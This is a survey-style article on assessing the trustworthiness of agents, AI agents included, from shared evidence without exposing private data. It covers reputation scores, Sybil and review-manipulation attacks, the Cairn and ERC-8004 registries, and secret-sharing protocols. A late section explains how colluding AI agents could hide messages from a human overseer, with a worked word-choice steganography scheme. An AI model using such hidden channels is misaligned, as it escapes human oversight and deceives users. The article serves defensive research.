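# Privacy-preserving trust assessment among agents that share behavioural evidence

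## What agents learn about each other and what they want to hide

Privacy-preserving trust assessment means using records of an agent's past conduct to judge whether it is reliable, without exposing the private information in those records. The agent may be a person, a company, a vehicle or a program that acts for someone. Research began in the early 2000s with online marketplaces, where strangers rated each other after a sale, and later spread to networks of sensors and vehicles. It now also covers AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks for an owner and deal with other such programs in the process.

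Suppose a small importer's AI agent must hire a contractor agent to reconcile a year of supplier invoices. The importer has worked with none of the three contractors available, but agents at other firms have, and they logged which files each contractor opened, which figures it changed, what mistakes it made and whether it corrected them. Those logs would largely settle the choice, but they also contain the other firms' bank details, purchase prices and customers' names, so an agent that forwards its log breaches its client's confidentiality. If the agent answers only "satisfactory" instead, the importer has nothing to check and can't tell whether the agent is the contractor's business partner.

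Here the contractor is the *subject*, the agent whose trustworthiness is in question. The importer's agent is the *assessor*, which must decide whether to rely on the subject. The agents at other firms are *witnesses*, which hold *behavioural evidence*. This is any record of what an agent did, such as a rating, a log, a receipt, a change to a file, a sensor reading or an update to a shared model. *SoK* (Gurtler and Goldberg, 2021), a review of 42 privacy-preserving reputation systems, uses the terms votee, requester and voter for these three roles. *Privacy-Preserving Reputation Systems based on Blockchain and other Cryptographic Building Blocks* (Hasan, Brunie and Bertino, 2021), a survey of 44, uses target, querier and source. One agent can hold several roles. In eBay's first decade, for example, buyers and sellers rated each other, so every witness risked a bad rating in return.

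### Direct trust and reputation

Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, define trust as an agent's belief that the other party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, when it could gain more by defecting. The possible gain matters because an agent doesn't need to trust a contractor that has nothing to gain by cheating. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, distinguish this belief from trustworthiness, the quality in the subject that would justify it, and from reputation. Reputation is the view that a community forms from ratings, reviews and referrals, so a trustworthy newcomer can have none.

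Direct trust rests on the assessor's own dealings with the subject. It requires no witness and exposes nothing to third parties, but strangers seldom have enough dealings with each other to support it. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, followed 1,000 eBay sellers through five months of 1999 and found that 89.0% of the buyer–seller pairs traded exactly once. A buyer in such a market has to rely on other people's experience, which a *reputation score* condenses into a number.

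A widely known score of this kind comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. With the negative reports included in the total, it is

score = (positive + 1) / (total + 2).

A contractor with seven good reports and one bad one has a score of (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8, and a contractor with no reports has a score of 1/2. The added 1 and 2 come from the assessor's starting assumption that every probability of good behaviour between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each report then shifts the weight towards higher or lower probabilities, which gives a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. One good report therefore raises a newcomer's score only to 2/3, while a hundred good reports out of a hundred raise it to 0.99, although a plain percentage would be 100% in both cases.

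The curve's spread reflects how much evidence lies behind its mean. Seventy-nine good reports and nineteen bad ones also yield a mean of 0.8, but the standard deviation falls from about 0.12 to about 0.04. An assessor who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether it is based on few reports or many.

The assessor combines witnesses' reports by adding up their counts. If one firm reports five good jobs and another reports two good and one bad, the totals are seven and one, and the score is 0.8 again. The assessor needs only the two totals, not the individual reports, which makes the score attractive to anyone who wants to keep ratings secret. Jøsang and Ismail also describe two refinements. *Discounting* gives less weight to reports from witnesses with poor reputations. *Forgetting* multiplies older reports by a factor between 0 and 1 for each newer report, so that a contractor's old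 work counts for less than its recent work. They also require the reports to be independent, so that no report counts twice.

The formula for combining ratings can obscure differences in risk. eBay displayed the number of positive raters minus the number of negative ones, so a seller with 100 positives and no negatives looked almost the same as one with 100 positives and three negatives. Resnick and Zeckhauser fitted a statistical model to 36,233 sales and estimated the risk of a problematic transaction at 0.18% for the seller with no negatives, 0.53% for the one with three, and 1.91% for a seller with no record. Past ratings predicted future conduct, though the model explained only a small part of the variation.

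### What may need hiding

The word "privacy" covers several different wishes here, and a technique that grants one of them may do nothing for the others.

Most obviously, agents want to hide the content of their evidence. The importer's witnesses do not want to hand over invoices, and Wu and Konstantinidis add that data holders also worry about whether the recipient will keep to the agreed purpose. Withholding the log and publishing only a score does not fully solve this, because changes in the score can reveal individual ratings. The contractor, for example, has a score of 0.8 after eight reports. A satisfied client would raise it to 0.82 after the next job, and a dissatisfied one would lower it to 0.73. Anyone who knows whose job it was and sees the score before and after can work out that client's secret rating.

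Witnesses may also want to hide who they are. Gurtler and Goldberg distinguish two properties: nobody can connect a witness with its report, and, more strictly, nobody can tell that two reports came from the same unnamed witness. The stricter property matters in practice because linking more reports to one unknown witness narrows down who it could be.

The subject also has data to protect. A contractor may wish to use a good record with a new client without letting that client trace its other jobs, and Gurtler and Goldberg list this as a property too. An exact score such as 0.8137 makes this harder because it is almost enough to identify the contractor. Gurtler and Goldberg therefore treat the ability to show that a score is above some threshold, without revealing the score, as a separate protection. For AI agents, the subject's data may also include its code, its instructions and the files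 it works on.

Agents may also want to hide the graph of who deals with whom, which is easier to overlook. When a law firm's agent rates a contractor that specialises in bankruptcy filings, the existence of the rating reveals something about the firm's clients, whatever the score. Encrypting the rating does not hide this if outsiders can see that one party sent the other a message.

For each of these, it matters whom the information is hidden from. Gurtler and Goldberg distinguish secrecy towards outsiders, towards everyone except a trusted third party, and towards everyone. Hasan and colleagues also distinguish adversaries by how they behave. A *semi-honest* adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it receives. A *malicious* one may do anything, including sending malformed messages to break the protocol or extract a secret. Parties may also pool what they know,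 and some systems protect a witness only as long as fewer than, say, half of the other participants do so.

### Retaliation

The early argument for hiding ratings was mainly about fear of retaliation, not confidential data. In the eBay data of 1999, buyers commented on about half of their purchases, and 99.1% of the comments were positive. Either nearly all buyers were happy or the unhappy ones kept quiet. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that sellers gave buyers a negative rating 1.2% of the time overall, but 19.4% of the time after the buyer had left a neutral or negative one. They rightly called this inconclusive evidence of retaliation, since a parcel lost in the post annoys both sides and may lead each to leave a bad rating.

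*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) provided better evidence a decade later, from about 700,000 eBay transactions in seven countries in 2006 and 2007. A problem such as a lost parcel should lower both ratings whoever writes first, but the correlation between the two ratings was 0.348 when the buyer wrote second and 0.884 when the seller did. The seller wrote second in over 85% of the cases where both ratings were negative. This alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because sellers also wrote second in over 70% of the cases where both were positive, but the timing suggests it too. Sellers who gave a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative one from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one. Buyers seem to have understood the risk, since those who gave a negative rating and did not receive one had usually waited for the seller to rate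 first.

A marketplace can reduce retaliatory and reciprocal ratings without cryptography. Bolton and colleagues tested a "blind" rule that withholds both ratings so that neither party can react to the other's, and Airbnb similarly holds reviews in escrow. eBay instead added a second set of ratings that only buyers give. Hasan and colleagues note that Airbnb reviews can still lean positive because they are personal and carry names, and that some researchers have therefore recommended hiding identities. *Supporting privacy in decentralized additive reputation systems* (2004), one of the first papers to propose secret ratings, addresses the same concern that scores misrepresent people when witnesses rate strategically, out of reciprocity or fear of revenge. It suggests that privacy for witnesses could make the ratings more truthful.

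The eBay figures are much stronger evidence that people have a motive to hide their ratings than that hiding them would help. None of the figures measures how people rate when nobody can trace the rating. Bolton and colleagues point out that reciprocity is also useful because it prompts people to report deals that went well, and that removing it entirely could leave a market with too many complaints instead of too few. Secrecy protects dishonest raters as well as customers who are afraid to complain.

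### Four attacks and two kinds of error

*Bad-mouthing* is giving falsely negative evidence about an honest subject. If a rival sends eight invented complaints about the contractor with seven good reports and one bad, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.44. *Ballot stuffing* is giving falsely positive evidence to raise a subject's score. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying.

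Both attacks are much easier for a party that can act through many seemingly independent identities, which is called a *Sybil attack*. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a logically centralised authority, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. The usual defence is an agency that certifies identities, but that agency then knows who everybody is.

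*Whitewashing* is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of an agent that sells poor goods, leaves as soon as it has the money and rejoins unscathed. Under the Beta score, a newcomer starts at 0.5, so any agent below 0.5 gains by starting again. One response is to treat newcomers worse. Resnick and Zeckhauser cite a result by Friedman and Resnick that, where players can shed their identities, some form of initiation dues is inevitable if trust among veterans is to last. These dues also fall on honest newcomers. On eBay, they took the form of fewer sales for new sellers. Hasan and colleagues describe the alternative of checking a participant's real identity before issuing a pseudonym, so that the record follows the person.

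An assessor who tries to catch any of this will make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* condemns an honest agent; a *miss* lets a dishonest one through. Moving the threshold trades one for the other, as Resnick and Zeckhauser's model of eBay sales illustrates:

| Good transactions refused (false alarms) | Bad transactions avoided | Bad transactions accepted (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
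| 25% | 57.2% | 42.8% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 18.5% |

The percentages don't show how many good sales a buyer must reject to avoid each bad one when misconduct is rare. Buyers left 173 neutral or negative reports on the 36,233 sales. At the mildest setting, a buyer would have turned down about 3,600 good transactions to avoid 56 bad ones. These figures also depend on what buyers were willing to report. If a buyer was too frightened to report a problem, the transaction was recorded as good.

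### The tools

*Secret sharing* splits a value into random-looking parts that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. To share the rating 7 among three servers, a witness might send them 43, 81 and 83, which add up to 207; dropping the hundreds leaves 7. Any two of the parts fit every rating from 0 to 99 equally well. Each server can add up the parts it holds from many witnesses, and the servers can then combine their sums to get the total without learning any single rating, which is one form of *secure aggregation*.

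*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server compute on encrypted values without decrypting them. For example, the server can add a thousand encrypted ratings to get an encrypted sum that only the key holder can read. Since the key holder could also decrypt individual ratings, designers often divide the key among several parties.

*Differential privacy* uses random noise to guarantee that one party's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1, so a smaller ε hides more but gives the assessor less accurate information.

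A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The party that publishes it can reveal the secret later but cannot change it. For example, a witness that commits to its log on the day of the job cannot rewrite the log after a dispute.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A contractor could use one to prove that the score inside a commitment exceeds 0.8. The proof does not show *source integrity*, which means that the committed data are the true data from the system that recorded them.

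An *anonymous credential* is a signed token that lets its holder prove facts about it without revealing who they are or allowing anyone to link one use to another. A marketplace could issue one with each purchase, so a buyer could prove they are a real customer without revealing which customer they are.

An *enclave* is an area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read, and *attestation* is the hardware's signed statement of which program runs there. Witnesses could send their full logs to an enclave after checking that its program releases only a verdict. They would then depend on the chip's manufacturer and on the program having no faults.

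### Where detection and privacy collide

To catch the four attacks, an assessor compares individual records, links them over time and checks who supplied them, but the tools hide this information. Eight positive reports give a contractor a Beta score of 0.9, whether they came from eight satisfied clients or from the contractor itself under eight names. The assessor can tell these cases apart only by noticing that the reports resemble each other, arrived within a minute, or came from identities that never deal with anyone else.

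Even Jøsang and Ismail's simple system depends on such knowledge. Discounting requires the witness's own reputation, and therefore some knowledge of who the witness is. Forgetting requires the order in which reports arrived, and the independence condition requires a way to recognise duplicate reports.

Gurtler and Goldberg find three broad ways in which designers keep scores honest, each with a drawback. Some systems appoint a trusted third party, which may then learn a great deal. In others, the assessor questions witnesses directly and so learns who they are. A growing number ask witnesses to prove that they did business with the subject, without revealing which transaction it was. This stops strangers from inventing complaints, but it would not have stopped the sellers of the painting from praising each other if they had traded with each other first.

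The eight cases that follow test how much detection a design can keep while hiding one or more of these things, and what drawbacks this brings. Full openness is an imperfect standard of comparison because even an assessor who had all the logs would miss some misconduct. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that AI agents can coordinate in ways that look exactly like innocent interaction, even to an observer who sees every message they exchange. Missing such misconduct should not count against a private system.

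## Sharing evidence openly: Cairn and the ERC-8004 registries

Cairn and ERC-8004 both publish the evidence on which agents judge each other, so they provide a baseline for detecting dishonest agents when no evidence is hidden. Cairn is a rating service for AI agents from the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on a blockchain, a public ledger that no participant can alter alone. Cairn's designers tested its scoring in simulations, where they knew which agents were dishonest. ERC-8004 went live in January 2026 and covers agents that take real payments, but nobody has a list of the dishonest ones.

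### How Cairn turns reports into a score

An agent that uses Cairn looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before relying on it, and rates it afterwards. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) defines a rating as a number from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with written descriptions of the levels so that different witnesses, the agents giving ratings, use the scale consistently. The witness adds a weight, which is 1 if it used what it is rating and 0.5 if it only inspected it. It can also attach evidence, such as a description of the task, the reasons for the rating, what went wrong and how long the job took. Cairn stores each rating in a log that only grows, and anyone can retrieve the ratings behind a score. The evidence is the witness's own account, since Cairn doesn't require proof that the job took place.

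The score is a version of the Beta score in which old evidence fades. Cairn keeps one total for good evidence and one for bad, and both halve every three days. A rating of 0.9 with full weight adds 0.9 to the good total and 0.1 to the bad. Cairn takes the mean of these totals as in the ordinary Beta score, then adjusts it for the amount of evidence:

confidence = (good + bad) / (good + bad + k)

score = confidence × mean + (1 − confidence) × 1/2

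where k is 3 in the live service. The last line, called shrinkage, pulls a score towards 1/2 when there is little evidence behind it. The contractor with seven good reports and one bad one still has a mean of 0.8 if all the reports are from today, but its confidence is 0.73, so its score is 0.72. After three days without a new report the score is 0.64, and after a month it is back to about 0.5.

Shrinkage also limits how much one witness can change a score. The worst possible report about a newcomer lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.46. Cairn returns the confidence with the score, so an assessor can distinguish an unknown subject (0.5 with confidence 0) from one with a long and mediocre record. When an agent asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out subjects with a confidence below 0.3. Two fresh reports with full weight are enough to pass this threshold.

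### Detecting bad agents in simulation

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that repeatedly chose a peer, gave it a job, saw whether it succeeded and rated it. They set k to 5 and averaged the results over 100 runs. For peers with a fixed probability of success, the final scores differed from the true success rates by only 0.017 on average. Such accuracy requires a lot of evidence. Under the formula, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score only 0.79 with 20 fresh reports. Cairn's live log held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, an average of about four each.

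Other peers, the "persistent liars", always gave wrong answers. Chard and colleagues used F1 to measure how well the scores identified these liars. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged agents that are liars and the share of liars that are flagged, so it is 1 when the system flags every liar and no other agents. It was 1.00 when agents picked their peers at random, 0.94 when they picked them with probability proportional to their scores, and 0.07 when they used only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2.

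This hard filter cuts off the evidence that detection needs. With k at 5, one bad report gives a previously unrated agent a score of 0.47 and a confidence of 0.17, both below the filter's limits. The agent then gets no further jobs, so nobody submits the reports that would confirm the verdict, and the one report loses influence over time. Weighted selection avoids most of the problem because a doubtful peer still gets an occasional job.

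However, F1 doesn't count failed jobs. Random selection gets its perfect result by repeatedly hiring liars, who then fail the jobs. An assessor that refuses to hire suspected liars avoids those failures. Filtering is harsher on an honest agent whose first job goes badly, because the agent gets no chance to correct its record. A private system that filters its peers this way would probably also detect few liars, because of the filtering rather than the secrecy.

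Forgetting old evidence can also let known offenders back into use. Cairn caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad, and it caught the rest in longer runs. But agents that avoid a known offender stop producing evidence about it. With k at 3, an agent with ten fresh reports of complete failure scores 0.18, and after nine days without work it scores 0.44. In the simulations, such agents gradually came back into use, failed again and had to be caught again. A longer half-life would keep offenders out for longer, but it would also slow the recovery of a service that had fixed its faults.

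The effect of dishonest witnesses depended on their share of the population. Some simulated agents gave every peer a rating of 0, and others formed cliques that praised their own members and condemned everyone else. Slander caused almost no false alarms while the slanderers were a minority, but the false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% as they approached half of the population. Detection of cliques collapsed in much the same way once the clique was no longer a minority. The change is sharp because an honest agent's mean rating settles near 1 − q, where q is the share of its reports that come from slanderers, and this drops below 0.5 as soon as slanderers write more than half of the reports.

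An honest majority is hard to guarantee when one party can open many accounts. The six simulated behaviours don't include such a Sybil attack, which Chard and colleagues acknowledge as a fundamental threat. Cairn requires an access key to submit ratings, so its resistance to the attack depends largely on how hard it is for one party to obtain many keys.

Assessors also have to find the relevant reports. Chard and colleagues gave Cairn's search function 894 task descriptions from its log and checked whether the tool or data source that the agent had used appeared in the first five results. It did in 65% of cases overall, but in only 34% of cases where the tool or data source had mostly negative reports, because the wording of a failure report tends to be less similar to the task description. An agent searching for help with a task is therefore more likely to miss the services it needs to be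 warned about.

### Who may review an agent under ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries for agents that belong to different organisations and have no earlier relationship. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and points to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry records feedback from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might repeat the job and lose a deposit if it reports falsely, or a program might verify a cryptographic proof or an enclave's attestation.

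Under this first draft, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to review it. This tied each review to an accepted task, but it gave agents a say in who could criticise them. The live version dropped this condition. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that any account may now post feedback about an agent, except accounts belonging to its owner or authorised operators. An owner can get around this restriction by opening another account.

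A feedback record holds the reviewer's account, the agent, a number and up to two free-form labels for what the number measures. It can link to a file with more detail, including the task and proof of payment, but the contract (the blockchain program that runs the registry) neither requires nor checks such evidence. A reviewer can revoke a record, which marks it as withdrawn but leaves it readable.

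Ethereum's later text of the standard represents each agent as a token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent and may transfer it. A buyer can therefore acquire an agent with a good record without having done the work behind it.

### What 155,000 reviews were worth

Xiong and colleagues collected all identity and feedback events on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. They could not study the validation registry because it was not yet running on any of the three chains.

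| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

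A genuine client might not attach proof of payment, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers had not mentioned. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that the main payment system for agents uses. This test misses clients who paid another way or used a free service, but it also counts a payment to anyone as a possible sign of real business. The low percentage makes it unlikely that most reviewers were paying customers who left out proof.

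The Sybil figures rest on weaker evidence. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent each reviewer money for transaction fees, and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source. Ordinary customers of one exchange or platform could also share a source, although the study excludes funding from contracts for this reason. Innocent explanations are less likely for the largest groups, whose members worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote an average of 387 records each. The percentages are best read as estimates of the share of reviewers in suspicious groups, not as counts of proven fraud.

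Manipulation costs so little because the registry's own summary function takes a plain average and the contract accepts almost any number. To move an agent with n reviews from its current average to a target, an attacker can post one review with the value

(n + 1) × target − n × average.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. Limiting reviews to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average by posting several top ratings. Eight of these would lift an agent with eight reviews from 80 to 90. The median agent has so few reviews that it needs only one top rating, which is the number shown in the table.

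Those prices apply to an assessor that relies on the plain average, which the standard warns against. Under the standard, assessors are expected to choose which reviewers to count and to leave serious scoring to other services. Xiong and colleagues reply that no dependable source of reviewer reputations exists yet, and that choosing one label doesn't help when reviewers use it differently. On Ethereum, the label "review" covers ratings out of 5 and out of 100. Cairn's fixed scale and shrinkage would block the single extreme review but would not create an honest majority.

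Manipulation is cheap, but it has not necessarily caused many people to lose money. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments that the study could attribute to it, which is 259 times the median cost of an attack but still a small amount. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether false scores led clients to hire bad agents.

### Limiting losses instead of finding liars

An assessor that can't tell which reviewers are genuine can still limit how much it could lose. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the single public score with a network of trust links, each of which sets how much money one agent will risk on another. A payment goes through only if chains of links from payer to recipient have enough unused capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the payer reports on the job. A positive report releases it and adds a direct link worth the amount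 of the payment, while a negative report permanently uses it up.

Suppose honest agents' links into a fraud ring add up to $20. Every payment from an honest agent to the ring must cross one of those links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk from the ring at any moment. Adding identities inside the ring doesn't change this limit. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, while under two rules based on public scores it grew in proportion to the number of identities. Admitting a payment between directly linked agents cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

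The guarantee covers the money at risk at any one moment, not the total loss over time. Payers who praise a fraudulent agent increase the limit. If a payer does not notice the fraud before the deadline for its report, the system releases the capacity and the ring can use it again. The sparse network also blocks honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph from Ethereum payments and tested it with 100 sample payments, of which 44 could not have gone through under any choice of route and the system admitted at most 50. In synthetic networks with more links, almost all payments went through when the system could split them over several routes.

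### What the public record gives away

Strangers, including competitors, must be able to read open evidence. Cairn's add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can automatically rate every web search and tool call, and its records may describe the task and give reasons for the rating. Cairn combines ratings for small variations of one web address but keeps ratings for individual records in the medical database PubMed separate, so a rating can reveal that somebody's agent read a particular medical paper. A series of such ratings could suggest what a drug company is working on, even without the reader's name.

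ERC-8004 goes further by linking two parties. If a law firm's agent reviews a bankruptcy specialist, the registry shows the firm's account, the specialist and the time. The optional file may add the task and a payment reference that anyone can use to look up the amount. Accounts don't have to carry real names, but an agent that advertises its services under the same account identifies itself. The funding traces that Xiong and colleagues used against Sybils can also connect several of an honest firm's agents to its wallet. Some reviewers also publish business results. On Base, 732 records are labelled "revenues", with a median value of about 1,660.

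Zhang and colleagues built their graph from 12,527 transfers, of which 10,899 (87%) repeated an earlier payment between the same two owners in the same direction. From these payments alone, an outsider could see which relationships lasted and roughly what they were worth. AgentValve depends on this visibility because anyone searching for a payment route needs to know who trusts whom and by how much.

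Several agents may share one wallet, however, so Xiong and colleagues often could not tell which agent had earned a payment, and a competitor would have the same difficulty. Some of the remedies they propose would close such gaps in the data. They recommend that each review refer to a real payment or a confirmed task, and that the registry group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity. These measures would make false reviews harder to post, but they would also expose more about honest clients unless the proof itself were private.

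### Evidence kept off the ledger

One way to publish less is to store the evidence elsewhere and put only a commitment to it on the blockchain. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes this for agents that write, repair and audit software. Each verified job produces an entry that records the agent, the task, the checking method, the result, the strength of the check, the time and any later dispute. Checks are ranked by strength, with a review by an expert who tries to break the code ranking above an automated test run.

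The framework keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. In the paper's example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but its ten security audits have passed only automated scans. A newer agent has an 85% success rate on 30 audits that experts reviewed by hand. For a security audit, a single score would probably rank the first agent higher, but the separate cards favour the second.

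The commitment does not make the evidence private. Chishti and colleagues suggest storing the records on IPFS, a file-sharing network where anyone with a file's address can download the file, so a client with confidential data would have to encrypt the records first. An assessor would then need a key, or someone to inspect the records on its behalf. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a blockchain cannot determine whether the information on it is true. Separate cards also create a privacy problem, because one client's verdict is easier to work out from a card with three jobs than from a score based on 500.

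Chishti and colleagues do not choose a privacy technique. They note that zero-knowledge proofs require extra computation and that the noise added by differential privacy weakens verification. They suggest private attestations for companies that can't show their source code to outside checkers, but do not design them. They propose the framework without running experiments, so they have no figures for how much privacy protection would reduce detection.

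### Coordination that complete logs do not reveal

Even an assessor with every message, rating and payment, all authentic, might not know who had acted. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that many companies let agents use the login of an employee or an existing service. When one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third, the log may record only the shared account.

They warn more broadly that agents can coordinate without looking suspicious, in part because agents can use steganography, which hides a message inside an ordinary one. They describe two malicious agents that post on a message board while a human overseer watches. The posts look harmless, but the agents use them to plan how to deceive another user.

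A simple version of the technique shows why reading everything may not help. Suppose an agent normally describes a job as "complete" half the time and "finished" the other half. The agent and a partner share a secret list of random coin flips, where heads stands for "complete" and tails for "finished". To send a 0, the agent uses the word that matches the next flip, and to send a 1 it uses the other word. Both words still appear half the time and in no pattern, so an observer without the list can't distinguish the agent's choices from those of an innocent agent. The partner compares each word with the list to recover the message. This works only if the agent's normal choice of words really is that random and the two have shared the list beforehand.

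Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe hidden coordination as a threat that multi-agent systems make possible, not one that has often been observed. Its results also remain visible. If two agents secretly agree to praise a bad contractor, its honest clients will still report failed jobs, and Cairn's simulations suggest that those reports prevail as long as honest witnesses are in the majority. But even complete logs may not show whether the favourable reports are independent, so openness is not enough to detect hidden coordination accurately.

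## Adding up ratings that nobody reveals

In *Supporting privacy in decentralized additive reputation systems* (2004), Pavlov, Rosenschein and Topol proposed that witnesses compute the totals behind a score among themselves, without a central service to collect the ratings. Their protocols and the ones that followed hide how each witness rated the subject but not who the witnesses are. The assessor needs their names to run the calculation and sends the list to every witness.

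### A total from shares

Suppose witnesses A, B and C have rated a contractor 9, 2 and 8 out of 10. Each witness splits its rating into three random-looking shares whose sum modulo 101 (the remainder after dividing by 101) is the rating. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other witnesses.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's rating | 40 | 85 | 86 | 9 |
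| Shares of B's rating | 17 | 58 | 28 | 2 |
| Shares of C's rating | 93 | 64 | 53 | 8 |
| Total held, modulo 101 | 49 | 5 | 66 | 19 |

Each witness reports only the total of the shares it holds. The three totals add up to 120, which is 19 modulo 101, and 19 is also the sum of the ratings. The contractor's mean rating is therefore 6.3. The modulus has to be larger than the highest possible sum, here 30, because otherwise two different sums could give the same result.

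If B and C collude, they have two of A's shares, 85 and 86, but they can't learn anything about A's rating from these without the third. Once the sum is public, however, they can subtract their own ratings, 2 and 8, from 19 to get A's 9. Even B alone can work out that the other two ratings add up to 17, so neither is below 7.

If n − 1 of n witnesses collude with the assessor, they can always work out the remaining witness's rating by subtracting their own ratings from the sum. Splitting the ratings differently would not prevent this, so perfect privacy is impossible. Dimitriou and Michalas (2012), in *Multi-Party Trust Computation in Decentralized Environments*, credit Pavlov and colleagues with this general result. If two witnesses remain honest, the colluders learn only the sum of those two ratings, although on a scale of 0 to 10, a sum of 0 or 20 would still reveal both.

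An outsider can also learn something about individual ratings from their mean. Hasan, Brunie and Bertino (2011), in *Preserving Privacy of Feedback Providers in Decentralized Reputation Systems*, calculate how much for ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. If two ratings have a mean of 0.8, neither can be below 0.6, but if five ratings have that mean, any one of them could have any value on the scale. A mean of exactly 0 or 1 reveals every rating, however many there are.

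A dishonest assessor might choose one honest witness and fill the remaining places with accomplices. Pavlov and colleagues therefore select the witnesses partly at random and offer privacy with high probability instead of certainty. If 20 of 100 potential witnesses are dishonest and the protocol selects ten, their simplest selection scheme includes at least two honest witnesses with a probability above (1 − 1/10) × 79/99, or about 0.72. The selection also leaves out honest witnesses whose ratings would have been useful.

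The other drawback is the number of messages. If each of 100 witnesses sends a share to each of the others, one score takes 9,900 messages. Hasan and colleagues calculate that, in the version that withstands malicious witnesses, the number of messages grows with the cube of the number of witnesses.

### Sharing only with trusted peers

Hasan and colleagues argue that sending shares to 99 strangers gives little protection if all of them might be dishonest. In their k-shares protocol, each witness instead chooses a few peers it trusts to keep a secret:

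1. The assessor asks the subject for a list of its witnesses and sends the list to everyone on it.
2. Each witness picks up to k others from the list.
3. It draws a large random number as the share for each of these peers, then calculates a last share that makes the shares add up to its rating.
4. It sends the random shares to the peers, keeps the last one and tells the assessor which peers it picked.
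5. The assessor tells each witness whose shares to expect.
6. Once these have arrived, the witness adds them to its own last share and sends the assessor the sum.
7. The assessor adds up the sums and divides by the number of witnesses.

The last share protects the other witnesses' shares. If a witness received only one share and had nothing to add to it, its message in step 6 would reveal that share to the assessor.

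To estimate its risk, a witness multiplies the probabilities that each of its chosen peers is dishonest. If it has 70% trust in each of two peers, the probability that both would betray it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If it instead chose a single peer with 99% trust, the probability would be 0.01. The witness can calculate this before it submits anything and withhold its rating if the risk is too high.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the peers' honesty is independent. If one company runs both peers, the risk in the first example could be 0.3 instead of 0.09. When everyone shares with everyone, all the other witnesses must collude to expose a rating, but here the k chosen peers and the assessor may be enough. Hasan and colleagues cautiously assume that the assessor can learn the last share.

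In return, the protocol needs at most 4n + kn + 2 messages for n witnesses, or 602 messages with 100 witnesses and k = 2. The amount of data grows faster than the number of messages because every witness receives the whole list of names. In this example, the messages carry up to 21,100 names in total, and doubling the number of witnesses would almost quadruple that figure.

A witness's choice of peers also reveals whom it trusts. Hasan and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen peers to bring the total to k, which can't weaken the protection because all k would have to collude to break it. The witness should use the same peers whenever the assessor repeats the query, since otherwise the trusted ones would stand out by appearing most often.

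A witness that finds too few trustworthy peers can abstain by sending out two shares that add up to zero and telling the assessor not to count it. Since abstaining shows that the witness distrusts the others, Hasan and colleagues suggest that witnesses also abstain permanently for a certain percentage of subjects, even when they have trustworthy peers.

Hasan and colleagues tested how often witnesses could protect themselves, using data from Advogato, a community of open-source programmers. Its 13,904 members had given each other 57,114 ratings at four levels, from "observer" to "master". A randomly chosen member queried the reputation of every other member with enough witnesses. A witness counted as protected if the probability that all its chosen peers were dishonest was at most 0.1. The share of witnesses protected was 72.5% for subjects with at least five witnesses, 81.7% for those with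 at least 25, and 87.4% for those with at least 100.

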